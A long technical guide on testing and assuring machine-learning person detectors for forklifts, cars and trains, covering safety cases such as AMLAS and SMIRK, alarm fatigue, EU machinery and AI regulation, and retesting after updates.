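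The dummy has to look like a person to the detector. Before the trial, the team should park the truck and compare the detector's scores for the dummy and for a volunteer in the same clothes, posture and place. If the dummy scores much higher or lower, the trial will mainly measure how well the detector recognises dummies. Any radar or heat sensor needs a similar check.

The truck should run at its top permitted speed with its heaviest load. The team should shuffle the order of the runs within each lighting condition, because a processor that heats up during the day could otherwise make the last posture tested look worse than the first. The team should also decide in advance which faults make a run invalid. Otherwise it may be tempted to discard only the runs that end in a collision.

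For each run, the team records the first detection, the start of braking and the remaining gap. If the truck never touches a dummy, the 95 percent upper bound on its collision rate is 0.9 percent for this mix of conditions, but 35 percent for a single combination with seven runs. If any combination produces a collision or a very small gap, the team should repeat it many more times and treat the extra runs as a separate test.

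Other machines need different test setups. For a crane, the team can place dummies under a light, soft load and let the load swing. For a robot arm, the team can add dummies that reach in with one hand. A train needs a closed section of track, with obstacles placed at its full stopping distance.

### Recording decisions without acting

Staged trials show how the machine handles chosen situations, but not how often it would stop needlessly during ordinary work. The team can find this out through shadow operation, in which a person drives and the system records what it would have done but does not control the brakes. The most informative moments are those when the system's recorded response differs from what the driver did.

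| Driver | System | What the team should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Would not brake | A missed person |
| Does not brake | Would brake | A false stop, or a person the driver overlooked |

These disagreements do not reveal people whom both the driver and the system missed, so the team also needs to review a random sample of footage from a separate camera, such as one on the ceiling. If reviewers check 100 hours with 20 encounters each and find no miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.15 percent, assuming the encounters are independent.

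In shadow operation, the system doesn't control the truck. When it would have stopped the truck, the driver carries on, so later images differ from those the system would have received had it braked. The recordings also can't show how a sudden stop would affect the load or the vehicle behind, or whether workers would start to step in front of the truck because they expect it to stop. After shadow operation, the team should let the system brake at low speed in a closed area before permitting normal use.

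### Alarm fatigue

If a system only warns the driver, its benefit depends on whether the driver keeps responding. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many unnecessary ones. A detector can cause it even if nearly all its detections are correct.

The forklift driver who has 160 encounters with people per shift and overlooks one person in 1,000 misses somebody about once in six shifts. At the lowest confidence threshold, the detector produces 12 false alarms per shift. If it warns of everyone it detects, the driver hears about 172 warnings per shift, and 93 percent of them concern a real person. However, more than 1,000 warnings sound for each one the driver needs.

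Removing every false alarm would barely change that ratio. It would help more to warn only when a person is in the truck's path and the driver has not begun to brake. The team would also have to test this rule for misses, since a wrong path prediction could prevent a necessary warning.

To measure fatigue, the team can compare how often and how quickly drivers respond in the first week and after two or three months. It should also record how often they turn down the volume, cover the camera or switch the system off. A short demonstration will not show these effects, because drivers are still paying attention to a new device.

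A vendor may report thousands of "prevented accidents" by counting every warning, even though the driver had already seen most of the people concerned. A drop in warnings can mean that people are working more safely, that fewer people were on site or that the detector is missing more of them. If only the vendor has measured a product's performance, the buyer should ask for the hours of operation, the number of encounters and the method used to find misses, then repeat the count on its own site.

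## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

By this stage, a team has a hazard analysis, test results, delay measurements and records of site trials. Someone still has to explain why this evidence shows that people can safely work beside the machine. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The method began in the UK. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a system should have a safety case from the start of development until it leaves service.

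*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case must contain an argument that the outcome is safe enough and state the scope within which that argument holds. A checklist is not enough, because it shows only that the developer followed certain practices.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test log, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the fact to the claim.

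Take the warehouse truck with a driver. The team claims that the detector misses at most 5 in 100,000 people in the truck's path, and its evidence is a log of 60,000 encounters without a miss. The log supports the claim only if several other claims are also true:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limit is strict enough | Hazard analysis, with measured rates of encounters and driver errors |
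| The test encounters resemble those on site | Comparison of the test with the ODD, condition by condition |
| The encounters are independent | Number of people, days and places recorded |
| The log contains every miss | A separate record of who was present |
| The truck runs the software that the team tested | Version and settings of the installed file |

If one of these claims is false, even an accurate log may not support the conclusion. Many engineers draw the whole structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. The drawing makes unsupported claims easier to find.

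### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such arguments for machine-learning components. It divides the work into six stages, each ending with its own argument, and requires 34 documents in total.

The fullest public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built to try out the method (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). They published the software, the data and the complete safety case for the component that recognises pedestrians.

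| Stage | What the team has to show | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component, and under what conditions | System description, ODD and hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | The component's measurable limits follow from the system's requirements | Performance and robustness limits, with a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing against those limits | Images from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects |
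| 4. Model learning | The developers chose a suitable model and it passes their own tests | Training log and tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model passes on data that had no influence on its development | Independent test on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | The component works in the complete system, which copes with foreseeable errors | 38 simulated driving scenarios and a log of known errors |

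The stages form a loop, so if a test fails at stage 5, the team can return to its data or its requirements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the first two stages similarly, with engineers working out how a pedestrian detector could contribute to each hazard and then setting requirements specific to the detector.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis is wrong, the component can pass all six stages and the machine can still be dangerous.

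### SMIRK's narrow task

The safety case for SMIRK is large, even though the system's task is minimal. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

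The system decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If it is under four seconds, the software checks the camera image.
2. YOLOv5s looks for a pedestrian, with a confidence threshold of 0.448.
3. An anomaly detector examines the part of the image around the box. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Pictures unlike the training images usually come out with larger errors, and SMIRK rejects an object if the error is too large.
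4. If the result also passes some simple rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes at full power.

The hazard analysis led to the third step. Borg and colleagues considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. A driver can still brake for a person the system misses, but can do nothing about sudden needless braking. They therefore let the anomaly detector cancel a stop, which would be hard to defend in a driverless machine.

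The simulator offers eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three and ran their internal tests on two others. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran the final test. Only that test used the last three figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This separates training data from test data much more strictly than a random split of images would.

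The final test also has limited variety. Of its 208,884 images, those with pedestrians come from only 1,848 scenarios, 616 for each of three pedestrian figures, with over 100 images per scenario. One of the figures revealed a weakness, but three are too few to show how the detector would handle the range of people on a real road.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed workers

The next table compares the final test results with the four limits on detection. The first two rows give shares of all images in the range, including some without a pedestrian, so these shares do not add up to 100 percent.

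| Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a pedestrian in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Raises at most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Misses a pedestrian twice or more in at most 1% (text) or 3% (results table) of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

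The detector alone broke only the limit on false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this by cutting false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK therefore missed a pedestrian in nine more images for each false alarm removed. (One table in the preprint prints 2,972 instead of 2,927, but 2,972 is the total for 80 metres.)

Geometric shapes, which stood in for unfamiliar objects on the road, had triggered nearly all the false alarms it removed. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a car encounters pedestrians and unfamiliar objects, and on how much harm each kind of error does. The test results cannot be used to decide this, because 97 percent of the test images contain a pedestrian.

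The results for the individual figures show who paid for the improvement. These counts cover all distances.

| Figure | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues label the last group "males", but the only male figure in the final test was the construction worker. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses, or 92 percent. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 percent of the images at that range, over the 7 percent limit.

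The safety case does not mention this. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most difficult group and checked them separately. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range, and within 50 metres the miss rate was only 0.8 percent. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Yet one of these, which the project's own reviewers had added during inspection, was to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

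A likely cause is the anomaly detector's training on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The worker's outfit may have pushed the error above the detector's limit. Comparing men with women could not reveal this, because the relevant property was clothing. A team is more likely to notice the problem if it names its slices after what the images show ("construction worker" rather than "male").

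SMIRK's design also makes each rejection more serious. Once the software rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. A car travelling at 45 km/h or less is already within 50 metres of a standing pedestrian when the time to collision drops to four seconds. If the anomaly detector rejects the first image at that point, the car will not brake for that person.

### What the limits can support

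Borg and colleagues give two different limits for SMIRK's failures on five-image sequences. The text requires that in 99 percent of sequences SMIRK misses a pedestrian at most once, while the results table allows 3 percent of sequences to fail. With the anomaly detector, 2.3 percent failed, so the component meets only the table's limit. The 2023 journal version of the paper still contains both limits. Until the developers justify the looser one, a reviewer should apply the stricter one and record a failure.

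The same result shows that the misses came in runs. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed a pedestrian in about 2 percent of the images that contained one within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4 percent of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but six times as many did in the test.

The 7 percent limit on misses comes from earlier research, and nobody derived it from a tolerable rate of harm. The 93 percent detection limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked by experiment that 93 percent was suitable for SMIRK, but showing that a detector can reach a limit does not establish that the limit is safe.

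A limit on failures per image also doesn't set a fixed limit for a whole encounter. If the first failure decides the outcome, as a rejection does in SMIRK, the system could miss up to 7 people in 100.

Even a miss rate of 7 in 100 could support a modest claim. Suppose a driver overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, and the braking system independently misses 7 percent of the people the driver overlooks. Collisions would fall from 100 to 7 per 100,000 encounters. The developer could claim that the system makes this driver safer, provided that needless braking does less harm than the prevented collisions would have. But that miss rate would not justify relying on the car to stop. For the driverless warehouse truck, which has a limit of 5 in 100 million encounters, it would be more than a million times too high.

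### The 25 braking scenarios

For stage 6, Borg and colleagues ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a geometric shape. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began braking for every pedestrian at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, which slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The gap would have closed in about one second, and a second of hard braking normally slows a car by several metres per second, so either the brakes acted very late or something in the simulation was wrong.

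The scenarios are a covering array chosen from 2,430 possible combinations. They cannot cover every pair of conditions, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Pairing each of the six pedestrian figures with each of the five directions of movement would alone take 30 scenarios, more than the set contains. Only one scenario has a pedestrian heading straight for the car, and in that one the car barely slowed.

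Twenty-five scenarios are also weak evidence of a low miss rate. If they were a random sample, 25 successes would give a 95 percent upper bound of 11 percent on missed encounters, and it would take 42 successes without a miss to support even the 7 percent limit. SMIRK braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker, but by the same calculation its miss rate for him could be as high as 53 percent. The team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent, and SMIRK passed these too, but runs so similar to the originals add little independent information.

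In the timing test, the pedestrian recognition component took a median of 22.0 milliseconds per image and a maximum of 51.6. The requirement of ten images per second allows 100 milliseconds per image. This is convincing evidence that the component was fast enough in the test, but the timings exclude the camera and the brakes, and they would not apply to a car's own computer.

Borg and colleagues also point out that nothing appears on the simulated road unless somebody has programmed it, so the detector faces few of the objects that cause false alarms in real traffic. All simulated pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes share another, much simpler one. The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, but a real safety case needs a named person or organisation to take responsibility for it.

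### Starting from a list of concerns

The German research project safe.trAIn worked on a harder problem, a driverless regional train on open track. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) notes that when the project began, no available safety standard described how to develop or assure a safety-critical system based on machine learning.

Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method within this project that starts from known weaknesses of AI. AMLAS follows the stages of development and makes no assumptions about how a particular kind of model tends to fail. The safe.trAIn method begins with a list of "AI safety concerns" from earlier research, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness, and has four steps:

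1. Safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts select the concerns that apply. Problems with synthetic data, for instance, matter only if the team uses such data.
2. They break each concern into goals specific enough to measure.
3. For each goal they write a verifiable requirement, one that the evidence either meets or does not.
4. They take the measurements, correct what falls short and measure again until the component meets every requirement.

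An assessor can filter the resulting table by concern, component or stage of development. Part of the table covers the robustness of the detector that finds the track in camera images. The last row gives one of the method's general examples.

| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks on the images are not relevant to this use | A team with safety, AI and railway expertise approves the written reasons |
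| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with the adverse conditions in the ODD, such as sensor noise, droplets and bad weather | Its score stays above a set limit in each condition separately |
| Lack of robustness | A search for unknown weaknesses finds none | Its score stays above a set limit on the images from that search |
| Poor choice of model | The developers had good reasons for their design | A set number of independent experts approve the reasons |

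Under the rule in the second row, the detector has to pass in each condition separately, so a good average cannot hide poor performance in one of them. If SMIRK's developers had listed work clothes as a condition and applied the 7 percent limit to it, they would have had to report a failure. The rule works only for conditions that somebody has listed, which is why the third row matters.

The first row shows how a team can exclude a topic and state its reason. In its risk analysis, the project team judged the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the images to be negligible. An assessor who disagrees can dispute that reason.

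Schnitzer and colleagues leave most of the numbers, including the limits on the scores, to each project's experts. They also acknowledge that addressing every concern does not produce an estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm. A team therefore still has to count missed encounters and compare them with a tolerable rate. The method helps show why that count can be trusted.

According to *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), the project ended in March 2025. The electrical engineering association VDE lists a safety case concept among the project's results. *safe train*, by the German standards institute DIN, says the partners designed a concept for a fully automated train system and validated it in a virtual test field, so the method has yet to be proven on a train in service.

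### New work on confidence and templates

A conventional safety case treats a claim as either supported or refuted, although the evidence behind it may be strong or thin. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach three numbers to each claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If a test has *r* successes and *s* failures, then

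belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

Their example is a YOLOv8 model that finds traffic cones at roadworks. It detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66 percent. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty to account for doubts about the data. During operation, a monitor counts a violation whenever the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately when one occurs.

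The quick drop is sensible, since belief in a safety case should fall faster on bad evidence than it rises on good evidence. The starting belief of 0.956 is harder to interpret because it is essentially the recall, not the probability that the detector meets a limit. The same 106 misses strongly support the claim that the detector misses at most 6 percent of cones and strongly contradict the claim that it misses at most 3 percent, yet the formula gives both claims the same belief. An upper bound on the miss rate would distinguish them.

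The monitor also needs the true number of cones, which Herd and colleagues could read from the simulator. A vehicle on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor or later human review.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results when working safety engineers use it. Proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The cone detector is one such example, so a team should not use the resulting confidence figure to decide whether a machine may operate.

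Lee and colleagues instead offer reusable templates, with separate catalogues of claims, arguments and evidence. They argue that traditional safety cases rely on a full specification and stable behaviour, whereas developers discover what a modern AI model can do only after training it. They focus mainly on generative AI, where there is often no correct answer to test against. Object detection is easier to test in this respect, because annotators can usually establish whether a person was there.

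Their proposal to have different people build and check a safety case applies unchanged to detectors. So does their warning that outside suppliers may alter their models in ways the system owner can't control.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 despite having a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety".

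The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons why it is, and may never look for the scenario in which it kills somebody. The regulator who reads the argument may then adopt the same point of view. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

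*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms, including that engineers get little guidance on what makes an argument effective and that the method depends on a good regulatory culture.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that assume engineers write the safety case only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that the same objection could be raised against any other safety activity. Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes*, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. The question is fair, but it shows at most that a strong approval system can keep the bias in check. Ladkin offered no measurements, and neither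 side has compared accident rates with and without safety cases.

SMIRK lends some support to both sides. Its developers noticed slightly lower accuracy for the child and examined the child's results closely, but overlooked those for the worker. They also accepted a result that their own text rules out. Nothing shows that bias caused either error, and either could have been a simple slip. But an outsider can find both errors only because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, reasoning and counts together, rather than just stating that the detector had passed its tests.

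The practical remedy is to have someone look for specific reasons to doubt a claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. Before the final test, a reviewer outside the development team should write down the most serious defeaters and the result that would confirm each. For SMIRK, one might have been that the anomaly detector rejects people in work clothes, which would be confirmed if SMIRK missed more than 7 percent of them within 50 metres. The team then has to report the result even if it is unfavourable, and withdraw or narrow the claim if the defeater is confirmed.

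Some researchers now use large language models to write safety cases or to search them for defeaters, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). Searching for defeaters is safer because a reviewer can dismiss a mistaken objection in a few minutes, whereas a fluent but mistaken argument can persuade an assessor that no further checking is needed.

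## What approval requires, and when a change means testing again

A machine must meet the law before a manufacturer may sell it. Standards are mostly voluntary, though following one is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law. Neither EU machinery law nor the pedestrian-braking rules for cars set a maximum miss rate for a detector, so the team has to set that limit from its own hazard analysis.

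| Field | Binding | Main standards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Vehicle regulations, including track tests of pedestrian braking | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | An approval authority in Europe, the manufacturer itself in the US |
| Machinery in the EU | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Harmonised standards, none yet for AI | The manufacturer or an independent "notified body" |
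| Trains in Europe | Approval by a railway safety authority | EN 50126, EN 50128, EN 50129 | An independent safety assessor |

### Cars

ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Hawkins's worked case, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in January 2025, shows how to use the three together for a stop-sign detector.

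The hazard analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of signs in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames must show a detection, and the braking distance determines how early detection must start. Under the resulting requirement, the detector must detect stop signs in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent is strict enough.

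The next step replaces these requirements with a single mAP requirement of at least 0.90. This is the weakest step in the example, because mAP does not show how many signs the detector misses within 80 metres. Hawkins wants the team to show that any IoU too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that any box too far from the sign also fails the mAP requirement. An assessor should ask for the 95 percent figure itself, measured at the threshold the car will use.

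ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the team to tell the vehicle's engineers if the detector meets its requirements only under some conditions. The engineers can then restrict the operational design domain (ODD) or add other protection.

The binding rules require tests of the whole car. In the EU, Regulation 2019/2144 has required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists in new car types since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The US road safety agency NHTSA adopted a similar rule, FMVSS 127, in 2024. It includes pedestrian tests in darkness, and as adopted it gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

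### Machinery in the EU

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers forklifts, cranes and industrial robots, but not cars or trains. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), most manufacturers may assess their own products. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts:

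- Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems when they are built into a machine. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must always take part in the assessment.
- Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer may assess these alone only if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed as a way to comply.

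Developers typically freeze a YOLO detector's weights before sale, so it stops learning. Lawyers and industry groups disagree about whether such a detector is "self-evolving".

On the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation, AI that has finished training falls outside Part A. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from the Austrian metal industry, takes this reading and cites recital 55. *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke, also excludes fully trained systems.

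Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. A frozen network still behaves in ways that nobody programmed, so in Intertek's view the risk the law addresses comes from the learning itself, whenever it happened. Intertek sells certification, and the Austrian group represents companies that would have to pay for it, so both have an interest in the answer.

The regulation's wording fits the narrow reading better. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and refers to the machine's "learning phase". Both phrases suit a system that changes after sale. But Intertek's argument about danger is stronger, because a detector that has stopped learning and misses crouching workers can be as harmful as one that is still learning.

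According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had released four chapters of its own guide to the regulation by November 2026, but the drafting group had still not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding even when finished.

The practical effect of the dispute depends on who sells the detector:

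| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector sold separately as a protective device | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Part A: notified body |
| Detector that a truck maker builds into an ordinary warehouse truck | Not listed: the maker assesses it | Part A: notified body, for the detector only |

EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery were available yet. A separately sold detector will therefore probably need a notified body whichever reading is correct, so the dispute matters mainly for built-in detectors. The regulation's safety requirements apply in every case, so the truck maker needs sound evidence even if nobody outside the company reviews it before sale.

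Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). If new AI requirements apply to the product, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

### The link with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery, alongside those of the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

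Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover topics such as risk management, data quality and monitoring after sale. Until harmonised standards on AI exist for machinery, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

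The disputed meaning of "self-evolving" could also determine which detectors the new requirements cover. The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. The requirements may therefore not cover a frozen detector built into an ordinary truck if "self-evolving" is read narrowly.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The general international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It covers three uses of AI:

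- AI performs part of a safety function, such as detecting a person.
- AI controls a machine, and a conventional safety function keeps the machine safe.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function.

A truck that uses a camera to steer but a laser scanner to stop belongs to the second group, and the team can assess the scanner under existing standards. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, recommends conventional technology wherever it can do the task, though the association expects to revise this advice as AI improves. For AI that cannot meet existing safety standards directly, TR 5469 proposes acceptance criteria for three stages of building and running the model.

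The TS 22440 series of technical specifications will follow the report. BSI describes the series as joint work by international committees on AI and on functional safety. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

Standards for protective sensors leave a similar gap. The part of IEC 61496 on laser scanners excludes complex classification of objects, and the broader IEC 62998-1 was still a draft in 2026. Before testing begins, a team that wants to use a camera detector as the only protection should therefore agree with the notified body on what evidence it will accept.

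### Trains

Some driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed tracks with platform doors, where designers can ignore unexpected obstacles. A driverless train on an open line has to detect them. Gleirscher and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the European rail standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 do not cover detectors that learn from data. These standards govern how engineers develop and check software, but a detector's behaviour also depends on its training images.

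At that time, the standards did not cover trains without drivers either, so they gave no tolerable failure rate for obstacle detection. The SIL 3 limit in the freight-train assessment came from research projects. Gleirscher and colleagues expect any official limit to be no stricter, but an authority could set a stricter one.

They propose to fill the gap with ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. The obstacle detector would have to satisfy UL 4600, while the rail standards would still cover the train's reaction to an obstacle and its switch to a restricted mode after a sensor failure. This division is sensible because it keeps proven methods for everything that does not use machine learning.

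UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address, but it does not prescribe methods or set numerical limits comparable to those of SIL. The team would still have to derive a permitted miss rate and show that the detector meets it. In an earlier evaluation, the same research group judged certification on this basis feasible for metro and freight trains on open lines, but this is the group's view, not a railway authority's decision.

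### Which changes void the evidence

Test results apply to one combination of trained weights, settings, camera, computer and place of use. If any of them changes, the team has to work out which results depended on it.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Miss and false-alarm rates in every slice, box margins, tests of monitors and second detectors | The full final test, and a comparison with the old version |
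| Confidence threshold | Misses if it rises; false stops and timing if it falls | Scoring of stored detections, then timing and site trials |
| Camera, lens or mounting | Everything measured from images, and the camera's delay | Staged encounters with the old and new cameras side by side |
| Processor or export format | Delay, and possibly the detections | Timing trials, and a comparison of detections on the same images |
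| Site | The mix and frequency of encounters, and the miss rate | The hazard analysis and a trial at the new site |
| Clothing | The miss rate for people who wear it | Staged encounters in the new clothes |

Retraining does not affect tests of the brakes, and new jackets do not affect the timing of the camera.

In Hawkins's example, the team accepted training images from a different camera than the one on the car because the two cameras had comparable performance and the same resolution. But the team's own requirement also covers the camera's position, which this reason does not address. Testing both cameras on a few hundred matched encounters would provide much stronger evidence.

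The legal test for a change is narrower than the technical one. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require certain further protection, such as a new protective device that involves changing the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again.

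Suppose a warehouse owner raises the forklift's threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 to reduce false stops. In the earlier example, this increases missed encounters from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The change may not count as a substantial modification if the forklift needs no further protection, but the old miss rate no longer applies. The regulation also forbids designs that let operators change settings in ways that could cause a hazard, so the manufacturer should lock the threshold. The machine must log each version of safety software loaded after sale and keep the record for five years after the upload, which helps investigators match an accident to the version that was running.

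### When a better detector misses different people

An update can raise mAP and still make a machine more dangerous. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 people with no false alarms, which gives it an mAP of 0.90. The new version finds eight distant people whom the old one missed but misses four crouching workers close to the truck whom the old one found. It finds 94 people, so its mAP rises to 0.94, but the truck can now hit four workers it would have stopped for before.

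To find such losses, the team can compare the two versions person by person, as it does after export, but on whole recorded encounters. In this example, the test has 3,000 encounters:

| Group | Encounters | Old version missed | New version missed | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 300 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| All others | 2,700 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 3,000 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 15 |

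After the update, the detector's overall miss rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 percent, but its miss rate for crouching workers rises from 1 to 3.3 percent. The old and new versions disagree about nine crouching workers, and the new version misses eight of them. If the update had made no difference for crouching workers, a result at least this bad would occur about 2 percent of the time.

The new version should have to meet the limit in every slice, and somebody should review each person it misses that the old version detected. The team should not wait for statistical proof of harm before rejecting an update, because a slice with only 30 encounters would seldom provide it, even if the new version were much worse. If the new version misses none of 299 independent encounters that the old version handled correctly, the rate of new misses in such encounters is at most 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

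Recordings make this comparison easier. Developers can also test every new version on a library of past missed detections to catch failures that return, but the library cannot replace the final test.

Replay also cannot test how the machine responds to the new detections. If the updated detector's boxes flicker more or sit slightly lower in the image, the tracker may react differently, so the team has to repeat some of the closed-loop and site trials.

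Frequent updates also give developers more chances to pass the test by luck. A version whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5 percent chance of passing the usual test. If developers submit 20 such versions, each with fresh test data, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 64 percent. The approval plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure, and the assessor should see every attempt, including the failed ones.

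### The safe.trAIn development cycle

Railway companies usually update safety software at intervals of months or years, because each new assessment takes a long time. A learned detector may need updates more often. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* gives three reasons to retrain: unexpected behaviour in service, changes in the surroundings, and new legal requirements that make further tests mandatory.

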